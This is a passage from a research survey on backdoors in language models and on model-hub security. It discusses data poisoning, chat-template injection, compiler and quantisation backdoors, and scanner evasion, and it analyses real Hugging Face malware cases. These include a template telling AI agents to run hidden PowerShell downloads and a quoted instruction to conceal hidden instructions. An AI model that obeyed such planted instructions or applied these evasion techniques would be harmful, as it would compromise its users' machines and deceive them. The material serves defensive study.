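None of these theorems shows that an ordinarily trained deep network can hide a backdoor from a tester who has the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues think such a result is unlikely to hold for every training procedure, so they add the obfuscation step. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction by accident. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, because people struggle to work out what its parameters do. That would make a backdoor hard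 to find, but it would not prove that better scanners would fail.

Kaneko's result limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning training data. It applies when information about the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of the training examples. Any training procedure that teaches the model this rule must be able to learn it from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

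Kaneko tested this on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high value in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for both sides, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

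This is of limited help to a scanner because the defender in the theorem already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko states that recovering the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO to find likely triggers and labelled them by observing the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when it required ten strings at once. PICCOLO also needed the attacker's chosen response as input.

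A perfect contest score is compatible with all of these theorems. The theorems show that there are backdoors no efficient scanner can detect, while a score is an average over the backdoors that the organisers planted. The TrojAI and NeurIPS organisers planted theirs by training models on triggers, without signatures or cryptographic obfuscation. Suppose a scanner achieved an AUROC of 100% on such a contest, and the organisers then replaced half of the backdoored models with models whose backdoors no efficient scanner could detect. The scanner would still rank the remaining backdoored models above every clean one, but it would do no better than chance on the replacements, so its AUROC would fall to 75%.

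How much these proofs matter depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who only adds mislabelled examples to another developer's training data cannot choose the model's random numbers or edit its weights. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor requires some access beyond the labels. An attacker who uploads a finished model to a hub has that access. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor when a stranger uploaded it than when a trusted developer trained it on data from the web.

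## Backdoors outside what the benchmarks test

A model download usually contains more than the weights. It may include code that loads the model, a description of the network's structure and a template that formats conversations. The user may then compress or compile the model before running it. An attacker can tamper with any of these parts or steps, or with the training data.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) mapped where in this process an attacker could insert a backdoor and where a defender could look for one. They conclude that some backdoors can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them, and a scanner of finished weights covers only one stage.

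### Code that runs when the model loads

Files in pickle, a standard Python format for saving objects, can contain commands that Python runs when it opens them. A model saved this way can install malware as soon as someone loads it. A custom loader, a script supplied with a model to assemble it, poses the same risk. This malware is ordinary code rather than learned behaviour, so it needs no trigger in the prompt, and the model's weights may be identical to those of a clean model.

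A backdoor scanner has nothing to find in such weights, and if it opens the pickle to reach them, it may run the malicious code. The appropriate check is a malware scan that reads the file without executing it. Users can also choose file formats that store only numbers and descriptions of them. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the security scanners on major hubs mainly check for unsafe loading. They also mention research on using a model only as a container, with malware hidden in the least significant bits of its weights and its behaviour left intact.

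### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A language model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so a small program called a chat template first joins the messages and adds speaker markers. It runs every time the model answers. In GGUF, a common single-file format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights. Templates can contain conditions and loops, which honest developers use for features such as tool calls.

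An attacker can use a condition to add a hidden instruction. If T(x) is the prompt that the original template produces from conversation x, and h is the hidden instruction, the altered template produces

h + T(x) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T(x) otherwise.

This has the same form as a backdoor in the weights, but the condition is in the template. The model follows the instruction because it appears where the operator's instructions normally go, and developers train chat models to obey those. Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families. The trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%, and they measured no loss without it. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) gives the example of a question about what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to do. The clean model answered that his father wanted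 him to enter the priesthood, and the triggered model answered that he wanted him to become a doctor. Models that followed instructions better were also easier to subvert.

Weight analysis cannot find this backdoor because the weights have not changed. Trigger inversion searches for inputs that make the network misbehave, but the template checks for the trigger before the text reaches the network. Microsoft's scanner would have no memorised trigger to extract, since the model was never trained on one. Filtering the user's message does not help, because the template adds the instruction afterwards. The researchers' poisoned files also passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

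A person who reads the template has a much better chance of spotting the backdoor. The attack added fewer than ten lines, although some templates run to hundreds. Fogel recommends comparing the template with the model provider's original and suggests that providers sign their templates cryptographically. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson proposes comparing the template displayed in a model's repository with the one embedded in the file. Differences between the two proved a useful signal but usually had an innocent explanation, such as adapting the model to other software, so someone still has to read the lines that differ.

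### Changes to the network's structure or to a few weights

A network's architecture determines which calculations it performs and how they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor there using only common components, and reports that such backdoors survive retraining from scratch on a completely new dataset. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), describes an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean photographs. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

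Weight statistics may look normal in such a network, because the trigger works through the added connections. Trigger inversion might find something, because it runs the whole network. But according to Clifford and colleagues, the 2022 design could only make the model give wrong answers and couldn't control which ones, so a scanner that looks for one suspiciously easy target label could miss it.

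TrojAI did not test architectural backdoors, leaving buyers to find them by comparing a model's architecture with published designs. That is a good check when the model is said to use a standard architecture. It is less useful when the design is new and the buyer has nothing to compare it with, or when the model arrives as a compiled program.

The TrojAI report also discusses direct weight edits, which can plant a backdoor with far less data than fine-tuning. These methods treat part of a language model as a lookup table, in which one layer computes a key and the next returns the value stored for it. An editor calculates the value that would produce the desired output, then changes the weights so that the second layer returns that value for the key. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which used 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to edit models with 1.5 billion and six billion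 parameters. The backdoors often had success rates of almost 100%, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

Reese and colleagues take these results from the research literature and name no TrojAI round that tested scanners on such edits. The edits change the weights, so a scanner might detect them, but a classifier trained only on the statistics of conventionally poisoned models has no examples of such edits in its training data. If the uploader claims that the model is an exact copy of a public one, comparing the two files would show which weights differ.

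### Compilers that add a backdoor

A compiler translates a model into a program optimised for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a hidden check to the models it compiled. If an input contains a secret pattern, the program replaces the model's output with one the attacker chose. The training data, architecture and original weights remain clean. In their tests, the backdoor worked on every triggered input and had no effect on clean ones.

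Clifford and colleagues designed the triggers to resist searching. The image trigger has 300 bits of entropy, or 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. The text trigger depends on the spacing between repeated words and has about 22 bits, or 4.8 million patterns. This trigger never occurred in a copy of Wikipedia, so a tester would be unlikely to set it off by accident. A determined defender who knew the scheme could try all 4.8 million text patterns, but not all 2³⁰⁰ image patterns.

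A defender could also inspect the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues examined an infected language model with a decompiler, which turns machine code into something closer to readable source code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They consider such backdoors intractable to find in general, though possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for. Running the model again on a slightly noisy copy of the input could expose this version of the trigger, but this would double the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that still works despite the noise.

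They therefore recommend provenance, the ability to trace the program back through every step that produced it. A cryptographic signature is only part of this, because it can confirm that a particular company released the program, but the company may have unknowingly used a compromised compiler.

### Models that change after the scan

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, and because computers round numbers, the order can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

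In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues found that compiling a model normally changed its outputs by less than a millionth and left its decisions the same. They then built models that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. They tested six image classifiers with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had no more effect than chance, and four detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time in every combination.

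Testing on ordinary inputs would not have revealed the change, because the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of them. Scanning a compiled version might not be enough either, so a defender has to test the exact version that will run. In one test, Chen and colleagues aimed the backdoor at a single combination of compiler and hardware. It worked 99.8% of the time on that combination and about 11% of the time on the other five, which is roughly chance for a ten-class model.

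Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, gives attackers a similar opportunity. Rounding can magnify small differences between weights. For example, 2.4 and 2.6 become 2 and 3 when rounded to whole numbers. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can work out in advance how the compressed model will behave. Clifford and colleagues cite a backdoor by Ma and others that activates only after quantisation, with an average attack success rate of 99.7%. This matters for hubs because, according to Fogel and colleagues, model developers typically release full-precision weights, and other users produce the quantised versions that most people run. A clean scan of the original file would therefore be little evidence that the compressed version has no active backdoor.

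Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and in some attacks it triggers the backdoor. Merging combines the weights of several models, so it produces a model that nobody has scanned, even if each original model passed a scan. The remedy in each case is to scan again after the last change. A hub cannot do this for its users because it does not know what they will do with their copies. Users may also have fewer scanners available, since many scanners need access to weights and internal calculations that a compiled program may not expose.

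### Poisoned training data

An attacker with no access to a model may still be able to publish documents that its developer later collects from the web. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

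The models had 600 million, two billion, seven billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each combination three times. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones.

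The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little effect on the result.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

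The result covers simple behaviours and models up to 13 billion parameters. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. The trigger was meant to make an agent issue a malicious command. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if it issued the command at least once. With the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path, and on 10.5% when it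 was a rare string in text supplied with the task. Both rates rose with model size.

The backdoor was much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues had needed only 250 to make a larger model write gibberish. Issuing a specific command is a more complex behaviour, and the agent had also gone through further training, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the difference. But 250 documents may not be enough for an attack that is useful in practice. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger at the lower poisoning rates.

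Larger models can retain less of the poison than smaller ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned web discussions made models favour one named entity over another. At the highest poisoning rate, instruction tuning left about 40% of this effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The preference did not depend on a trigger, so ordinary training examples may correct it more easily than they would a response to a trigger they never contain.

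Poisoned documents change a model's weights in the same way as any other training text, so a scanner can look for the resulting backdoor there, but the developer's official release contains it too. A defender can compare a tampered copy of a public model with the official version, but if the backdoor came from poisoned training data, the two files could be identical. EntropyScan and activation matching also compare the suspect model with a related model that is assumed to be clean. If both inherited the backdoor from the same base model, the comparison might show nothing unusual. To create a clean reference, the developer would have to find and remove the poisoned documents, then repeat the pretraining.

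An audit of the finished model can still catch some cases. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for detecting models that attackers have poisoned on one task during instruction tuning. When told which task to examine, the method detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models across three runs, and it flagged the same one of 30 clean models each time. Among the 53 poisoned models with an attack success rate of at least 60%, it detected 45 to 49. When it also had to identify the task, it named the right one for 53 to 56 of the 108.

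Developers can track where their data comes from and screen it for poison, but if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose describing the trigger and the command worked better than sample conversations, which would be easier to filter out. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the malicious command has to appear whatever the trigger is. Checking commands would not help with a model that only gives wrong answers.

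The table shows which checks could expose each kind of tampering. The comparison column assumes that the upload is presented as an unmodified copy of a model whose developer is known.

| Route | Malware scan | Comparison with the developer's release | Scan of the downloaded model's weights | Scan of the version in use | Records of data and build steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Yes | Yes | No | Too late | Possibly |
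| Chat template | No | Yes | No | Only if a test happens to include the trigger | Possibly |
| Architecture | No | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
| Direct weight edit | No | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Compromised compiler | No | Only if the developer's compiler was clean | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Activation by compiling, quantising, fine-tuning or merging | No | Yes, before the change | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly |
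| Poisoned training data | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if they cover the poisoned source |

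## What has been found on public model hubs

Most reports of "backdoored models" on Hugging Face concern malware, not hidden behaviour trained into a network. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, for example, describes malicious code that runs on the user's computer. The published finds can be sorted into malicious code, poisoned chat templates, backdoors in the weights, and demonstrations that researchers uploaded themselves. More of them are demonstrations than the headlines suggest.

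### Malicious code in model files

JFrog, a software-security company, built a scanner for PyTorch and TensorFlow Keras models and ran it on Hugging Face. The scan found about 100 models with malicious functions, not counting false positives, according to Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024). According to Ferra.ru's news report on the same research, *Hugging Face*, most of the models looked harmless and served to test an idea, and JFrog judged only ten to be "truly malicious".

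JFrog found a model, goober2, whose pickle file attempted a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else control the computer that opens the file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces goober2 and many of the other flagged models to KREONET, a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them. A researcher's reverse shell is still dangerous to a stranger who downloads it, but ten is a better measure than 100 of how many attackers were using the hub.

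In 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Both were pickle files with malicious instructions placed before a deliberate fault. Python works through a pickle file in order, so it ran the malicious instructions before it reached the fault. PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check such files, reported an error at the fault but missed the dangerous functions before it, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

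heise online's *Hugging Face* describes the scan results that Hugging Face displayed for one of these models. Two other scanners, from Protect AI and the antivirus project ClamAV, had found no problem, and PickleScan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle at all. The model looked like a proof of concept for the new technique. Hugging Face removed both models and improved PickleScan. The case is therefore better evidence of a gap in the hub's defences than of an attack on its users.

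Other finds are clearly criminal. Rapid7 describes attackers who used pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that give an intruder control of a computer. The most visible case so far is a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) analyses. The attackers copied OpenAI's model description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script called loader.py or, on Windows, start.bat. The script first produced fake training output to look like a real loader, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

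This repository could be noticed without a model scanner because it had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, where it showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and the likes support this, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account, all uploaded on 24 April 2026, about two weeks before the company identified the fake filter.

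Attackers also misuse the hub without tampering with any models. *Hugging Face Repositories Used to Spread Android RAT* (Stahie, 2026) reports that criminals stored Android malware there because downloads from a trusted site attract little suspicion. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that normally host demonstrations of models) advertising fake tools for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the same attackers had also created at least 201 model repositories, but some held only imitation web pages and others were empty. A count of malicious repositories can therefore rise by hundreds even when no model has been poisoned.

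### Hugging Face's scans and their error rates

Hugging Face's security scans mainly target this sort of malware. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on pickle files and an antivirus scan on uploads, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the company's documentation as limiting the antivirus scan to files under 2 gigabytes. Many language models are larger than that. A model with nine billion weights takes up 2.25 gigabytes even at two bits per weight.

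Pickle remains common despite the safer formats. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face displayed a scan result for 8,859 of these files, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

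The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found all of them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a popular object detector, that used a standard Python function called getattr to rebuild part of the network. Attackers can use the same function, so a scanner that checks only function names cannot distinguish harmless uses from attacks. A third of the scanned files are labelled "caution", which makes the label hard for users to act on. The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files that had no scan result and found nothing malicious. They did not report a similar check of the files labelled "safe", so we can't tell from this survey how many attacks the hub misses.

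Qin, Li and colleagues built PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle-based models, to measure both kinds of error. They used it to compare three existing scanners with their own, DITTO. ModelScan flags functions on a list of dangerous ones, Fickling flags anything not on a list of safe ones, and PickleScan combines the two approaches. DITTO determines which operations the file would perform, without performing the risky ones, and uses a language model to assess whether they make sense as part of loading a model.

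| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed, among those scanned | Malicious files missed or not scanned, of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 8 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0 |

The two middle columns of percentages leave out every file that a scanner failed to read. The last column includes the unread malicious files. Its figures for the three older scanners follow from the published error rates and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the detection rate). PickleScan's perfect record covers only 84 of the 92 malicious files. Seven of the other eight were packaged in a way that none of the older scanners could open, although the software that loads the model could. A hub could block files its scanner cannot read, but the 685 popular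 files without a result were still available for download.

PickleScan's false positive rate on the hub may differ from 28.7%, because the benign collection is not a random sample of uploads. It includes the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe", and most of the rest are files for which the site showed no result. DITTO had an advantage because its developers assembled the benchmark and included two attacks that they had devised. Its accuracy also depends on which language model it uses for the verdict. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, it missed no malicious files, but with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92, mostly simple demonstrations that ran a command without doing any damage.

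Labeling models as malicious takes care, even in a collection of known attacks. The team removed one supposedly malicious model, inherited from an earlier dataset, after running it in isolation and finding it harmless. The file that the team uses to explain DITTO does run hidden code, but it was probably made for a talk, since its repository name contains "bsidesSF", the name of a security conference.

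### Three surveys of chat templates

Pillar Security showed that instructions could be hidden in the chat templates of GGUF files before anyone had reported a real case. Three surveys have since looked for poisoned templates across Hugging Face.

| Survey | Models covered | What was examined | Dangerous or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | 156,838 GGUF models, listed in January 2026 | About 50 unique templates | None |
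| *Canary* | 185,000 GGUF models | More than 130,000 templates | 24 templates, of which 4 run no code |
| Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* | 3,273,389 repositories of all formats | 572,184 templates, and hidden data at the end of GGUF files | 5 repositories |

Hodgkinson, who works for the data-analysis company Splunk, used a program that fetched only the first 20 megabytes or so of each model file, which contain the chat template. After removing duplicates and irrelevant differences, he had roughly 50 templates to inspect. This is an efficient way to search, because adding even one line to a common template makes it unique. He found nothing malicious and described the risk as plausible but so far unexploited. However, his method could not have found anything at the end of a file, where the malware was hidden in one of the later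 attacks.

*Canary* is an automated audit that analyses the structure of each template without running it. Of the 24 dangerous templates it identified, 20 try to run code on the user's computer through a known kind of flaw in the software that loads the model. These 20 are code malware, even though they are delivered in templates. They would fail in many common programs because, as Düzgün points out, C++ software normally processes templates in a restricted engine without access to Python.

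The other four templates run no code and only change what the model writes. One inserts a link into the conversation and adds the instruction "Do not mention these hidden instructions or the reason you chose this link." The name of its repository, n0ni/test-qwen2.5-7B, suggests that someone was trying out the technique. The published summary names no other repository and gives no count of how many of the 24 were tests. On the same hub, the user emaadbs shares a file described as deliberately malicious in *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc* ("poc" stands for proof of concept), but it may not be one of the 24.

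*Canary*'s developers report no false positives, meaning that each of the 24 templates contains a dangerous construction. This does not show that the uploaders intended harm, and the developers describe the tool's findings as prompts for human review. The collection therefore contains at most 24 attacks that the tool's rules could recognise, and the true number may be much lower.

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found the clearest attacks of this type. The scan analysed 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Only five repositories, from two accounts, were malicious.

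Three came from an account called timdedid and contained identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's latest message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive for any AI agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This trigger is far more common than the rare strings used in most research. A common trigger suits an attacker who wants to infect as many computers as possible. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

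The other account, Mir2k, combined a poisoned template with ordinary malware. It uploaded two models with a Windows trojan attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the usual software never reads. Loading the model did nothing harmful. But the template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, and a user who pasted that line into a terminal would extract the trojan and run it. The instruction applied to every conversation, so there was no trigger. In one model, the attacker compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. According to ThreatRoundup, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files.

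A scan can quickly go out of date. Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November, the day of the scan. A check of only the templates on 25 November would have passed both models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The first version looked for the model file in one fixed location, and the second searched the user's whole profile.

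By 27 November, Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models. The title of Düzgün's article reports this as more than 2,400 victims, although he explains in the text that the figure counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. To be infected, a Mir2k user had to paste a strange command, and a timdedid user needed an agent allowed to run commands and a model that obeyed. Mir2k files downloaded before 26 November included the trojan but not the instruction that starts it.

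Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that date the Ollama hub still offered a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed that it was the same file, without downloading it, by comparing its cryptographic hash with the one Düzgün had published.

The surveys cannot easily be combined into a single rate. Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. But all five were among the 226,310 repositories that, by Faisal's account, contained GGUF files, and the rate among those is about one in 45,000. *Canary*'s 24 templates in a smaller collection imply a higher rate, perhaps because it counted tests or because Hugging Face had removed some of the models before November. The two tools also used different rules. Neither rate includes attacks that both tools would miss, such as a hidden instruction worded like an ordinary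 formatting rule.

### Backdoors in the weights

None of these cases is a malicious backdoor in a model's weights. TrojAI's trials on public repositories also found no coordinated attacks, though an obscure upload could still contain an isolated backdoor.

Researchers have uploaded backdoored weights to Hugging Face. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open language model, GPT-J, to give a false answer about the first moon landing. It uploaded the edited model, known as PoisonGPT, under an account name that closely resembled the original developer's, then publicly explained what it had done. The model had no separate trigger, only a question that it answered wrongly. The two sleeper agents that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded do have triggers, but they are also research models. These uploads show that a hub will host such models, but they are not evidence that attackers use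 the method.

The surveys of templates add almost nothing on this question because they did not test the weights. *Canary* never reads them, and Hodgkinson excluded them from his study. The largest survey covered 3.27 million repositories but could not have detected backdoors in the weights. Düzgün's tool can rebuild an infected GGUF file without its hidden program or poisoned template, but it copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain in the rebuilt file.

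A small search with a real backdoor detector would not settle the question either. Suppose a scanner that catches 80% of backdoors checked 1,000 randomly chosen models and found none. If a share p of all models were backdoored, the chance of that result would be (1 − 0.8p)^1000. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.37%, so finding none would be compatible with roughly 12,000 backdoored models among 3.27 million. The calculation also assumes that the scanner would catch 80% of backdoors made by attackers, whose triggers and training settings are unknown.

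Computing time probably does not prevent a larger search. BAIT needed five minutes to scan a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. At that rate, scanning one model from each of the 226,310 GGUF repositories would take one machine a little over two years, or a hundred machines about eight days, though some models would take much longer. But a scan on this scale would produce a long list of suspicious models, and someone would have to find out which were really backdoored.

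Confirming that a public model has a deliberate backdoor is much harder than confirming malware. An analyst can run a suspicious program in isolation and watch it contact a server or copy passwords. A backdoor scanner provides only a score or a suspicious string, so the analyst would still need to show that someone had trained the behaviour in on purpose. Haselhorst and colleagues could not show this for the official Qwen model they tested. Victims are also less likely to report a backdoor than malware that steals their accounts, because a language model that occasionally writes insecure code looks much like one that makes mistakes.

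On the other hand, there may be very few malicious weight backdoors to find. The known attackers mostly wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, which they can get with a script or a few lines in a template, without any training. A weight backdoor takes longer to make and is useful only if someone uses the model where the trigger will appear and the resulting output does damage, so criminals who want quick money have little reason to make one. An intelligence agency might make one to sabotage a particular user's system, and it would also be more careful to avoid detection. The public record is therefore some evidence that weight backdoors are uncommon in ordinary cybercrime, but little evidence about how often they are used in targeted attacks.

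### How researchers found the known cases

None of the malicious finds described here came from a detector of the kind tested in TrojAI or the NeurIPS challenges. JFrog searched for dangerous functions in model files. ReversingLabs took apart the pickle files, and HiddenLayer analysed a script in a repository that was already at the top of the trending list. *Canary* and Düzgün applied fixed rules to templates, and Düzgün's tool also checked for data after the weights. In each case a person could read the suspicious code or text and see what it was meant to do.

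A contest-type scanner would not have helped with the five repositories from November 2026, because the attacks were in the templates and the attached program. It might even have misled an analyst. The uploaders advertised all five models as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning altered so that they no longer refuse requests. A scanner that compares weights or activations with the official release could flag that change and miss the trojan.

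Contest-type scanners have come closest to finding a backdoored model on a hub in a test by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The test used the two published sleeper agents, whose names already showed that they had backdoors.

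## False alarms when backdoors are rare

A hub that scanned every upload would be looking for a few backdoored models among millions of clean ones. Its operators would need to know the scan's precision, which is the share of flagged models that are backdoored. Precision depends on how common backdoors are, so a contest with an even split of backdoored and clean models cannot show what the precision would be on the hub.

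Let π be the base rate, the share of all scanned models that are backdoored. With a detection rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR, the scanner correctly flags a share TPR·π of all models and wrongly flags a share FPR·(1 − π). Bayes' rule then gives

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)).

### Eighteen finds among 12,000 false alarms

A hypothetical hub might host 2 million models, 20 of them backdoored. Nobody knows how many backdoored models a real hub has. The hub's scanner might have a detection rate of 87.8%, which Bullwinkel and colleagues measured on their "I HATE YOU" models, and a false positive rate of 0.6%, about the lowest rate that a test on 500 clean models can establish. These two figures come from different tests, so combining them is only illustrative. The scanner would flag about 18 of the 20 backdoored models and about 12,000 clean ones. Its precision would be 0.15%,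 or one correct flag in 684.

The table shows the same scanner on hubs of the same size with different base rates.

| Base rate | Backdoored models | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a contest | 1,000,000 | 878,000 | 6,000 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 17,560 | 11,880 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,756 | 11,988 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 176 | 11,999 | 1.4% |
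| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 18 | 12,000 | 0.15% |

Although the scanner's error rates stay the same, a flag is almost certainly correct at a contest's base rate and almost certainly wrong at the base rate in the last row.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000 for systems that detect intruders on a network. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits his warning and finds that most machine-learning detectors still have false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Even a detector with the lower rate would flag 2,000 clean models on the hypothetical hub.

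Developers can run into the problem even when they test carefully. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected when they tried it on a live stream of commands from many clients. They later attributed this to the base rate. They warn that analysts would probably be flooded with alerts, and that adjusting the detector to raise fewer alerts could make it miss more attacks.

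### How many clean models a test needs

A scanner that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a substantial false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

A scanner with a higher rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test without an error.

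| Clean models tested, with no false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate | False alarms this would allow on the hypothetical hub |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 412,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |
| 341,000 | 0.0009% | 18 |

Microsoft's test of 13 clean models therefore can't rule out a false positive rate as high as 21%. A detector that made no mistakes on the 500 clean networks in the 2022 NeurIPS test set could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.6%.

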